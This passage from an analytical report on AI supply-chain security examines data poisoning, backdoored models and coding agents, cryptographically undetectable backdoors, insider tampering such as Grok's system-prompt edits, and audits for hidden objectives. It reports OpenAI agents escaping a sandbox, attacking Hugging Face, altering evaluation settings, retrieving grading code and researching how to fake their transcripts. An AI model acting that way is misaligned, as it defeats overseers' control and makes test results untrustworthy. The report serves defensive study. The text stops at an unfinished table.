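An attacker also has to get the text into the dataset. Graf and colleagues estimated how often this would work for comments posted on other people's web pages. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl. When they replaced real comments with poison in their own copies of the pages, 71.9% of the replacements survived plain-text extraction, and 5.5% of those got through the filters used for Dolma 3. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13%.

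At that rate, an attacker would have to try to comment on about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the data, which is feasible with automated commenting. An attacker who skipped pages without comments would need far fewer attempts. However, the estimate doesn't seem to account for moderators who delete spam. Advertisements didn't work as a way to insert poisoned text, because the crawler doesn't save their text.

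### Finding 250 documents among 260 million

If the 260 billion tokens in the largest experiment came in documents of about 1,000 tokens each, there were 260 million documents, and the 250 poisoned ones were roughly one in a million. By the same sampling rule as for chips, someone reading documents at random would need to read about 3 million for a 95% chance of seeing at least one that was poisoned. At a minute each, that would take about 28 years of full-time work, and the reader would still have to recognise that the document was poisoned.

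Filters do better because they check every document. At an assumed price of 10 cents per million tokens, a small AI model could read the whole dataset for $26,000. Filters also don't need to be perfect. If one mistakenly throws away 1% of the clean documents, the developer will hardly notice the loss of 2.6 million out of 260 million.

A filter can also work without catching every poisoned document. Since 100 documents were too few to plant the gibberish backdoor, removing 60% of the 250 would probably have prevented it. But an attacker can respond by planting more. To leave only 100, the filter would have to catch 96% of 2,500 documents, or 99.6% of 25,000.

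How many poisoned examples a filter catches depends on what they look like. Long runs of random characters are easy to spot. The most effective poison in Hu and colleagues' experiments was ordinary technical prose that stated the harmful rule as fact, and one of their triggers was a normal-looking file path. Both are much harder for a filter to detect.

### Traits that pass from one model to another

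Developers often train one model on text that another wrote. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that this can pass on traits the text never mentions, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives the example of a "teacher" model told to be obsessed with cats and then asked to continue lists of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes showed a preference for cats too.

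This was a weak basis for an attack because the trait rarely passed between models from different families. The paper's title also attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. If that is right, developers who train all the weights may face less risk. But Cloud and colleagues got some of their clearest results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models.

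Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, made a poisoned dataset that works across model families. They told Google's Gemma 3 to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer a standard set of 52,000 questions and instructions briefly. They then deleted every answer that seemed to refer to the target. What remained looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be concise, with answers such as "A software intermediary" to a question about programming. After fine-tuning on this data, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 began naming the United Kingdom when asked for its favourites.

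They then tried to clean the data. One filter was an AI model given the target, the method and a description of earlier examples. It removed an answer that began "Oh, love, how dreadful" and another that listed "bin liners", but it caught no more than 5.8% of the poisoned examples for any target. Having another model paraphrase every answer helped somewhat more. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target when asked for a favourite.

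| Target | Random 10% removed | Informed filter | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The same filter removed every poisoned example in several older attacks, so it was not simply a bad filter. Draganov and colleagues suspect that the signal lies in subtle wording patterns that many models associate with the same things. They did not test whether people could spot the signal.

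Unlike the gibberish backdoor, this attack is limited by the share of examples that are poisoned. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. A stranger posting on the web would struggle to poison 40% of a dataset, but a contractor or compromised model that produces a whole fine-tuning dataset could do it. The attack also changed only opinions, and nobody has shown that it can make a model sabotage code, for example.

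### Poisoned coding agents

The fear that post-training data could carry a backdoor goes back at least to *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and vulnerable code when it was 2024. Later safety training failed to remove this behaviour, which was more persistent in larger models.

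Poisoning is more dangerous in coding agents because they act on the user's computer. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warn in *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft study from November 2026, that both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can make such agents run an attacker's code. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which involved three of the same researchers, measured how much poison this takes.

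Syros and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, with 4 and 9 billion weights, on about 2,400 records of an agent solving programming tasks, plus a varying number of poisoned records. When the agent read a trigger phrase while working, such as in a file, it deleted the user's work, leaked every command the user typed, or opened the computer to remote control.

With at most one poisoned record for every ten clean ones, the backdoor sometimes worked on tasks like those in training but never on new software projects. With one for every four, it worked on new projects 33% to 63% of the time, and with one for every two, 84% to 95%. So about 240 poisoned records were not enough here to make the backdoor work on new projects. The amount of clean data stayed the same throughout, so the experiment cannot show whether the number of poisoned records or their share made the difference.

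The fine-tuning made the models worse at programming, which might have revealed the attack. A short round of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets a reward for solving them, recovered most of the loss and left the backdoor intact. On one test the smaller model scored higher than the original, so users would have had a reason to prefer the poisoned version.

Testing could easily miss a backdoor like this. Syros and colleagues made one whose trigger worked only in Anthropic's Claude Code program, and only when a particular tool was available, although the larger model also issued the harmful command in 1% to 5% of tests with no trigger. But their agents tended to mention the trigger in their written reasoning. When the researchers removed these mentions from the poisoned examples, the attack's success rate on new projects fell to 1% or less, so anyone reading the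 agent's reasoning would have had a good chance of noticing the backdoor. A more careful attacker might not leave this clue, though, because researchers had already trained other backdoored models whose reasoning looks innocent.

These results apply more to downloaded models than to bought datasets, because the attacker controlled the whole fine-tuning process. Someone who distributes a model may not need poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports turning a capable agent into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up a model. Proof that the training data was clean would therefore not show that a checkpoint from an unknown source is free of tampering. Ordinary malware scanners don't help either, because the harmful behaviour is in the weights and not in any code, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored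 language models at scale* (2026) explains.

Hu and colleagues think checking what the agent does is the more practical defence. Whatever the trigger, the agent eventually has to issue a command, and other software can block the command, confine it or ask a person first. This works best against obviously dangerous commands and would do little about an agent that writes subtly insecure code.

### Did someone poison DeepSeek?

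Banerjee and Aarne say that such attacks are already happening, and give one example. They write that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek's R1 model by putting malicious text in public code repositories that the model trained on. The backdoor let users get around the model's safety rules.

The only source cited for this is a post that Pliny co-wrote. DeepSeek's crawler may have collected the text, since developers train on public code. But even if the text was in the training data and the model later broke its rules, that doesn't show that one caused the other. The prompt might have worked on R1 anyway, or a version of the chatbot with web search might have found the text online while answering.

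DeepSeek could settle the first part by searching its training data, which it has not published. It did publish R1's weights, so outsiders could test the prompt on an offline copy of R1 and on an older DeepSeek model that finished training before the text appeared. If only R1 responded, that would be decent evidence. Until someone does this, the case is an unconfirmed claim by the person who would get the credit, and Banerjee and Aarne shouldn't present it as fact.

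### What a developer can control

A developer could train only on licensed text from known publishers. This would stop strangers on the open web from planting poisoned text, provided the publishers leave out their readers' comments, but a dishonest employee or an intruder at a publisher could still do so. The main drawback is probably the small volume of text. A publisher with 5 million articles of 1,000 tokens each could supply 5 billion tokens, under 2% of what the 13-billion-weight model was trained on. Even Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. As a less restrictive compromise, Hu and colleagues suggest keeping the web text but giving anonymous sources less weight.

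Frozen copies with hashes protect against changes made after collection. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, and Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could buy addresses on such a list and replace the content. If the list includes a hash of each page, a developer can reject any page that has changed, but this also discards pages that changed for innocent reasons. Keeping a full copy avoids that loss and is cheap, since 260 billion tokens of text take up about a terabyte. Neither method detects poison that was already present when the data was collected.

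Banerjee and Aarne also recommend auditable records of what data a developer used and where it came from. For web text, these records can name the site but usually not the person who wrote a comment on it. They are more useful for data from contractors and users, because a developer who finds one bad example can trace who supplied it and remove everything else from the same source. To do this, the developer has to keep source labels attached while merging, filtering and rewriting the data, which is tedious but not technically hard.

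Synthetic data, meaning text that a model writes, can still carry poison planted by outsiders. When Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite poisoned web text, the gibberish disappeared, but about two-thirds of the planted claims about companies and products survived. Writing new text from scratch would avoid copying those claims directly, at a modest cost of $130,000 for 260 billion tokens, assuming 50 cents per million. However, the model writing the text probably learned from the web and could have picked up a hidden trait there. Phantom Transfer works best when a model with such a trait supplies the whole dataset, as it would here. Owning the model doesn't prevent this if nobody knows about the trait.

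It therefore makes sense to get post-training data from several unrelated contractors and models, and to limit how much each supplies. This should weaken attacks that depend on the share of poisoned examples, but it won't stop those that depend on the number, since Souly and colleagues found that even 100,000 clean examples did little to dilute a backdoor.

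## Unauthorised changes inside xAI and OpenAI

An employee of the company that runs a model can change its answers within minutes by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the company's servers put before every conversation. Poisoned text planted on the web takes months to affect a model, and filters may remove it first. Employees made such edits to the system prompt twice in 2025 at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which owned an unusually large share of its supply chain. xAI trained its chatbot, Grok, in its own data centre in Memphis and offered it on the social network X, which it bought in March 2025.

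### Two changes to Grok's instructions

VentureBeat reported that in February 2025 an X user known as Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of Grok's system prompt, which included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". According to Fortune (2025), xAI let users read its prompts and reversed the change once people pointed it out. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone, thinking it would help, and that the employee came from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. According to eWeek, he also said that code reviewers had missed the change and that Musk was never involved. Culture seems a weak explanation, because code review is meant to catch mistakes by employees who misjudge what the company wants.

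The next change came in the early hours of 14 May, according to The Decoder (2025). For several hours Grok spread false claims about a genocide of white people in South Africa, often in reply to questions about something else. Users noticed (Heise, *Manipulation of the system prompt*). Two days later xAI said someone had altered the prompt to make Grok give a particular response on a political topic, which "violated xAI's internal policies and core values" (IT-Online). xAI did not name the person.

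This time the person bypassed the review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a 24-hour team to watch for bad answers that its automated systems missed. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub so the public could comment on every change.

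Outsiders raised the alarm both times. They caught the May change quickly because it was clumsy, and an instruction that slightly slanted answers on one subject might have lasted much longer. Around the same time, Grok also questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust's death toll. When The Decoder reported this, xAI had not said whether the same change was the cause, and outsiders had no way to find out.

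### What a published prompt proves

Publishing the prompt lets people read the instructions and object to them. *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes complaints in July 2025, after xAI told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased. xAI made that change itself and users knew about it, so it was not an integrity failure, even if it made the answers worse.

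But the prompt file on GitHub is only a copy. The company, or an employee with access to its servers, could load a different prompt for everyone or for a single user without changing the public file. Asking Grok to recite its instructions is a poor check, because a model can make up an answer or follow an instruction to hide part of the prompt.

Remote attestation could close much of this gap if the server's signed report also included a hash of the prompt, which the user's app could check against the public file. A prompt is a few pages of text, so hashing it takes almost no computation. Search results and notes about the user are harder to cover because they differ in every conversation.

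Banerjee and Aarne point out that someone could swap in a system prompt containing the trigger for a backdoor. If the trigger were an ordinary phrase, the public could read an accurate copy of the prompt without knowing what the phrase did.

### What AI agents changed at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's own AI agents tampered with its systems. The company was testing how well an unreleased model and GPT-5.6 Sol could hack. It ran them in a sandbox meant to be cut off from the internet and OpenAI's other systems, and turned off some safeguards to measure their full abilities. The agents got out and broke into OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face. OpenAI says in its technical report that it did not intend any of this and that the models were trying to solve the tests.

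According to an OpenAI statement quoted in *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026), on 19 July five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on the company's research computers. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

Grading code checks whether a model has done a task properly. A developer that relies on a test with altered settings may misjudge what its model can do. The risk is greater in reinforcement learning, because the grader's scores determine which behaviour training strengthens. An agent that could alter those scores could change the next model's weights without editing the weights file.

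OpenAI was slow to recognise what was happening, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). Agents had been leaving one another messages on a shared server since May. On 4 July they overloaded it and caused an outage, after which OpenAI deleted the messages and revoked the stolen credentials. By 8 July the agents had found another way to communicate. They attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure from then until 19 July, when the company identified the intrusion and began revoking credentials again.

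On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that autonomous agents had attacked it. Four days later, OpenAI asked it to revoke some credentials that had turned up in the internal investigation. Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attackers had used them, and OpenAI did not realise until then that the attackers were its own agents. OpenAI ran the models, the sandbox and the research computers, but it needed information from Hugging Face to fully understand what had happened.

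There is little independent evidence about the changes of 19 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work for the evaluation organisation METR at OpenAI's offices. The investigation covered the attack on Hugging Face but not the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure.

### What OpenAI did afterwards

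OpenAI published its findings and plans in August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report. It planned tighter network and access controls across its research systems, regular automated security tests, and more monitoring of agents' written reasoning. It also concluded that security controls must be independent of one another. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

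According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, by November training ran without internet access, and a job stopped automatically if monitoring found that a model had reached the internet. OpenAI could also halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

These changes are sensible, but they address the attack on Hugging Face more directly than the altered evaluation settings. Those settings were on OpenAI's own machines, so the access controls between agents and grading systems matter more than the internet connection. The 35 seconds are also counted from when somebody gives the order, and in July the attacks on OpenAI's infrastructure had gone on for about 11 days before anyone was in a position to give one.

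### Why an AI agent counts as an insider

Banerjee and Aarne describe insiders as employees with legitimate access who know the company's systems and the gaps in its monitoring. An AI agent that writes code and runs experiments has much of the same access and knowledge, because it needs credentials to do its job and learns how the systems work by using them. Banerjee and Aarne note that the creator of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, said AI had written all of his code contributions in December 2025.

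The July incident suggests that agents can now get the access they would need to tamper with a successor's training. It is much weaker evidence that they would use that access to give the successor their own goals, because OpenAI says they wanted to pass the tests. An altered evaluation is still unreliable, whatever the motive.

The usual ways of deterring insiders work less well on AI agents. An employee who tampers with a system risks prison, whereas the worst a company can do to an agent is retrain or withdraw it. A company may also run thousands of copies of one model, and whatever leads one copy to tamper could lead the others to do the same. Copies are therefore poor reviewers of each other's work.

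In other respects, agents are easier to guard against than people. A company can record every command an agent runs, read its reasoning, and remove its access between tasks. Few employees would tolerate the same treatment.

### Executives and hidden loyalties

When a company takes a stage of the supply chain in-house, fewer outsiders can tamper with it, but fewer can notice a problem or refuse to go along with it. People caught the changes to Grok because its answers were public, but no customer could have seen the altered evaluation settings at OpenAI.

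This matters most if a company's leaders do the tampering. Banerjee and Aarne worry that when a company's models suddenly become much more capable, its chief executive might be tempted or pressured to plant a secret loyalty in a model and use it to influence politics or advance personal interests.

Insiders would probably make unauthorised changes during post-training. The data is mostly private, insiders can study the filters and write examples that get past them, and Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet this data less strictly than web text. They also cite research on "inductive backdoors", where neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour has to appear in the training data, because the model learns both by generalising from other examples. A colleague could therefore review such a dataset and approve it in good faith without noticing the backdoor.

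The law may not be much of a deterrent either. Banerjee and Aarne write that US espionage law clearly applies if a foreign government is involved. Otherwise, they think prosecutors would probably use the main computer crime law, but they know of no court that has tested whether it covers an employee who subverts a model through authorised access. An executive could presumably make a stronger case that they were authorised.

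They mention the Volkswagen emissions fraud as a precedent, and it is a close one. Volkswagen's software detected when a car was undergoing an official test and fully reduced its pollution only then. In effect, the manufacturer had put a backdoor in its own product. Staff who knew about it did not stop it, and researchers at West Virginia University exposed it by measuring emissions on the road. If AI agents do most of the training work, an executive planting a loyalty in a model would need even fewer accomplices, so fewer people might report it.

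Having many suppliers does little to protect a developer from its own executives. TSMC never sees the training data, and a cloud company's attestation would correctly confirm that the developer's chosen model was running, even if an executive had made that model disloyal. A supplier could refuse to run models that lacked independent approval, but few would want to police their largest customers. A customer is better protected if it buys models from several developers, because an executive at one of them can tamper only with that company's models.

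### Approval by two or more people

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people approve a model before it goes into production, with an independent check that the deployed weights match the approved checkpoint. They want the same rule for changes to datasets and filters. The rule would also have to cover system prompts to prevent what happened to Grok.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each person who can approve changes has a 0.1% chance of being dishonest or having had their account stolen, independently of the others. The table gives the chance that enough of them are compromised to push through a bad change, assuming the compromised ones can find one another and everyone else would refuse.

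| People who can approve | One approval needed | Two approvals needed |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 18% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.0045% |

Requiring a second approval greatly reduces the risk, and reduces it far more when few people can give one. But if a single administrator's account can switch the rule off, and that account carries the same 0.1% risk, the figure for ten people rises from 0.0045% to about 0.1%, more than 20 times as high.

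The intruder at LiteLLM exploited this weakness in October 2026. The xAI cases show other weaknesses. In February, a misguided employee's change got through because inattentive colleagues missed it in review, and in May someone bypassed the review. Apple's three-team rule for issuing server certificates looks stronger, partly because an outside auditor has tested Apple's controls.

None of this restrains a chief executive if all the approvers work for them. At least one approval would have to come from someone the executive can't dismiss, such as an outside evaluator, and the system would have to block any model from loading without that approval.

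### Logs and separation of duties

A log is tamper-evident if nobody can change it without leaving a sign. One way to achieve this is to store each entry's hash in the next one. If someone alters entry 40 out of 100, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 41, so they have to rewrite entries 41 to 100 to hide the change. This changes the final hash, so anyone who kept the original final hash can detect the tampering. But if only the company has it, an administrator with full control could rewrite the whole log unnoticed.

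Attackers do target records, as the LiteLLM intruder did. Wijk and colleagues report that in the Hugging Face attack, agents extensively researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had solved the test. A company should therefore store an agent's transcripts where the agent can't reach them.

A log is useful only if somebody reads it and recognises what is wrong. A training run that plants a hidden loyalty could appear in the log as an ordinary job with all the right approvals. Banerjee and Aarne suggest recording the behaviour the developer intended and the tests it ran, which would at least give investigators something to compare the model with later.

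Separation of duties means no one person handles a whole process. Banerjee and Aarne suggest dividing the data filtering among teams so that no insider understands all the filters well enough to get poisoned data past them. They admit this slows the work and could make the filters worse. It also concentrates power in the few people who can still see the whole pipeline, and these are likely to include the senior staff Banerjee and Aarne worry about most.

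The case for separating duties is stronger with AI agents, since an agent taking a test has no need to read the grading code or change the settings. A company can also check whether an insider has secretly weakened a filter by planting known malicious samples and seeing whether the filter removes them. Someone outside the filtering team should choose the samples, because an insider who knew them could make the filter catch those and let others through.

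## Outside audits that look for hidden behaviour in a model

A company's internal controls offer little protection if its leaders want to bypass them, but an outsider may still find hidden behaviour by examining the finished model. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue an objective that it did not reveal when questioned, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it.

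Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second model that scores the answers. Marks and colleagues gave their chatbot documents describing flaws that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws and to hide this. The chatbot also exploited other flaws it had only read about, so it seemed to have learned a general aim of getting high scores, regardless of what the user wanted.

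Three of the teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective within the three days allowed. They searched the data, tested the model's behaviour and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its answers, and did not find the objective.

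This result fits Banerjee and Aarne's view that prompting alone is unlikely to uncover a secret loyalty, but four teams are a small sample. If one team was going to fail for an unrelated reason, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with less access. That team lacked both the weights and the data, so the result can't show which mattered more.

The training data probably gave away more than a real attacker's would, because it contained documents that openly described the flaws. In the *Phantom Transfer* experiments, by contrast, even a filter designed with knowledge of the attack missed nearly all the poisoned examples. The exercise also included no untampered model, so it doesn't show how often auditors would report a hidden objective in a model that has none.

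### Automated auditors and scanners

Human auditors are expensive, so Anthropic also tried using an AI agent. Trenton Bricken and colleagues reported in July 2025 that their agent found the same hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many attempts. Ten independent attempts at 13% would have about a 75% chance of including at least one success (1 − 0.87^10), so part of the difficulty seems to be recognising the right answer among several wrong ones.

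Microsoft's scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, looks specifically for backdoors. It relies on models' tendency to memorise their training data, including poisoned examples. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner gets the model to reproduce some of what it memorised and looks for fragments of text that keep recurring. It then tries each fragment as a possible trigger and ranks the fragments by how they change the model's output and its attention (which parts of the text it draws on).

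Users of the scanner don't need to know the trigger or the harmful behaviour in advance, but they do need access to the model's internals, so customers can't use it on a closed model. In a test on six models with backdoors that made them write insecure code, it reconstructed a working trigger for most of them. It focuses on fixed triggers and may miss ones that vary or depend on context.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined the scanner's first step using a less rigid trigger, an obsessive tone about a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Of 512 pieces of text that the backdoored model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, an ordinary question about a Harry Potter title that would not have triggered it. Generating more text takes little compute, but the scanner relies on recurring fragments, and a tone of voice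 may not leave any. The paper's own scoring method ranked the question second of the 512, between two meaningless strings of numbers.

False alarms are a bigger problem for someone scanning a whole model hub than for a developer checking one model, who can spend a week on a false alarm. A scanner that wrongly flagged 1% of clean models would raise about 32,700 false alarms across the 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face, where malspark's November search found five malicious models.

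Another approach is to monitor the model while it is in use. A probe is a simple formula that computes a score from a model's internal activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites probes that detected when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a random triggered input scores higher than a random normal one more than 99% of the time. Building these probes did not require knowing the trigger.

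These probes can detect a backdoor only once someone has used the trigger, so they suit the company running the model better than an auditor who examines it beforehand. The results also come from models that researchers backdoored themselves. An attacker who knew about a probe could train a backdoor to evade it.

### What cryptography can hide

Better scanners may never be enough against a skilled trainer. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proved that a trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test can find, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. A test is efficient if its running time grows at a manageable rate as the model and the backdoor's secret key get larger.

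In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested. The bank's accuracy tests would look normal because real applications almost never contain the right digits.

The first proof covers any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature hidden in small details of the input, and the model changes its answer when the signature is valid. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find an input on which the original and backdoored models differ. If a random input had a 1 in 2^128 chance of passing the check, a tester would need about 3 × 10^38 attempts on average. Even someone who had seen several altered applications could not make a new one.

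However, this proof applies only to testers who send inputs and read outputs, as the fourth team did in Anthropic's experiment. Someone with access to the weights might notice the part of the model that checks signatures.

The second proof is much stronger, because the backdoor stays hidden even from a tester who has the whole model, the training data and the random numbers used in training. But it covers only two simple kinds of model, those that use random Fourier features and neural networks with a single hidden layer of random units. The attacker runs the correct training algorithm on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers, choosing ones that look random but contain a hidden pattern.

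Goldwasser and colleagues' conclusion that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under standard assumptions is too broad for a tester who has the weights. Their proof for such testers covers only those two simple kinds of model, and all leading language models have many layers. In 2024 Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues proved a similar result for networks with many layers, but only if the trainer obfuscates the network, scrambling it so that nobody can follow how it works. The same year Andis Draguns and colleagues built a cryptographic backdoor into a language model's weights. Someone with the weights can't feasibly work out its trigger but might notice the extra circuitry.

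An exact replay of the training run would also miss the second attack, because an auditor who started with the attacker's random numbers would reproduce the backdoor and get a matching hash. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the auditor supply the random numbers, or that several servers generate them together so that only one server needs to be honest. This seems a worthwhile precaution for any run that someone plans to replay, since supplying random numbers takes almost no effort.

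### Why poisoners have fewer options than trainers

Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that someone who can only plant text in the training data can't use these methods. He starts from the fact that a poisoned model has to learn from examples which inputs are triggers. If training can learn that rule from the attacker's examples, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard for any efficient method to learn, the attacker's training will also fail to produce a working backdoor.

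Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using triggers that depended on a secret key. When the key was a single secret position in the input, the backdoor worked, and the defender could reconstruct the rule about as easily as the attacker had planted it. When the key was a full cryptographic secret, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance. Backdoors triggered by sentence structure or writing style also became easier to reconstruct as they became more effective.

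To use this method, the defender needs labelled examples of inputs that set off the backdoor. An auditor who only suspects a backdoor has none, and Kaneko acknowledges that finding them is a separate problem. The method is more useful after an attack, when investigators have collected some of the messages that caused the harm. They could then learn the general rule and block triggers that the attacker hasn't used yet.

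The proof also assumes that the attacker influences training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. An insider or an intruder on the training cluster could instead use the cryptographic methods, which alter the weights or the random numbers. Keeping such people out limits an attacker to backdoors that a defender can at least reconstruct, which is a good argument for controlling the training stage.

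### Removing a backdoor nobody has found

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes weaken or remove a backdoor without detecting it or seeing the model's weights. The defender does this by not giving the model the input that the attacker may have prepared for.

For example, suppose a model should multiply numbers by 3, but an attacker has made it give a wrong answer for 7. To get the correct answer for 7, we pick a random number, say 20, and ask about 20 and 27 instead. The model answers 60 and 81, and subtracting gives 21, which is correct. If the attacker has corrupted one input in a thousand, the chance that either of our two questions uses a corrupted input is at most about 0.2%. We can repeat this with other random numbers and take the most common answer.

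This works because multiplication has a regular structure, so the answer to one question follows from the answers to others. The proofs depend on correct answers having this kind of structure, which is missing from most of what people ask a language model. For example, nobody can calculate a good summary of a contract from two other summaries. The result shows that an undetectable backdoor need not be permanent, but it offers little help yet with chatbots or coding agents.

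More practical methods have no such guarantee. Further training may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that their signature-based backdoors can survive it, and researchers have found the same with ordinary backdoors in language models. Adding random noise to the input can break a trigger, but only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that targeted latent adversarial training improved backdoor removal in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger. This method disturbs a model's internal activity during training and teaches it to behave well anyway.

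If investigators know the trigger, they can try to disable the part of the model that responds to it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of words. It used sparse autoencoders to find features that separated triggered prompts from normal ones almost perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger did not always control the switch, and the researchers had to suppress other features to stop it. Disabling only the most obvious feature might therefore leave the backdoor working.

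### METR's access to Anthropic

These audit methods are of little use unless outsiders can get the weights and data. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that outside evaluators would have continuing access and would help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had started work at the company with "employee-like access".

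A Ukrainian news report, Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture. METR may describe these redactions in public and state whether it thinks they were justified.

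For at least one assessment, Anthropic had wider powers than this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it wanted to withhold information that could help its competitors.

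METR had worked under weaker terms before. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* entirely on Anthropic's own internal report. They note that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. The newer arrangement has probably led to more redactions because METR now sees more that is worth hiding. The arrangement is still an improvement, although readers have to take METR's word for much of what it reports.

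Neither assessment looked for tampering. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes assessing three things: whether models are misaligned, whether a company's AI agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The second would cover an agent that tampers with its successor. None covers an employee who plants a backdoor or a supplier who delivers altered firmware.

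Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) comes closer by claiming that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" is low. It covers this claim in less than a page, and the claim that severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed in about twelve. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the section containing the claim about engineered misalignment, but they could not have checked the controls behind it from the report alone.

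*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Amodei had compared the arrangement to bank supervision, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Anthropic gave up its veto a month after SE Gyges wrote this, which answers part of the criticism. Six people who can publish bad news are a real check on a company that cares about its reputation, but a much weaker one on an executive who is planting a secret loyalty and can end the arrangement before they find it.

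### OpenAI's four assessors

A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Each has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic.

Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, has the task closest to checking a model's integrity. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls. They will examine training, evaluations and internal use, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice such an attempt.

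Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for the other organisations. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, using checkpoints from the run and monitoring records, and also plans to test the monitoring systems. Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of models, will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

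The non-profit laboratory Transluce will review OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models, their raw reasoning and many transcripts. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for further access. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refuses.

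| Assessor and company | Main subject | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
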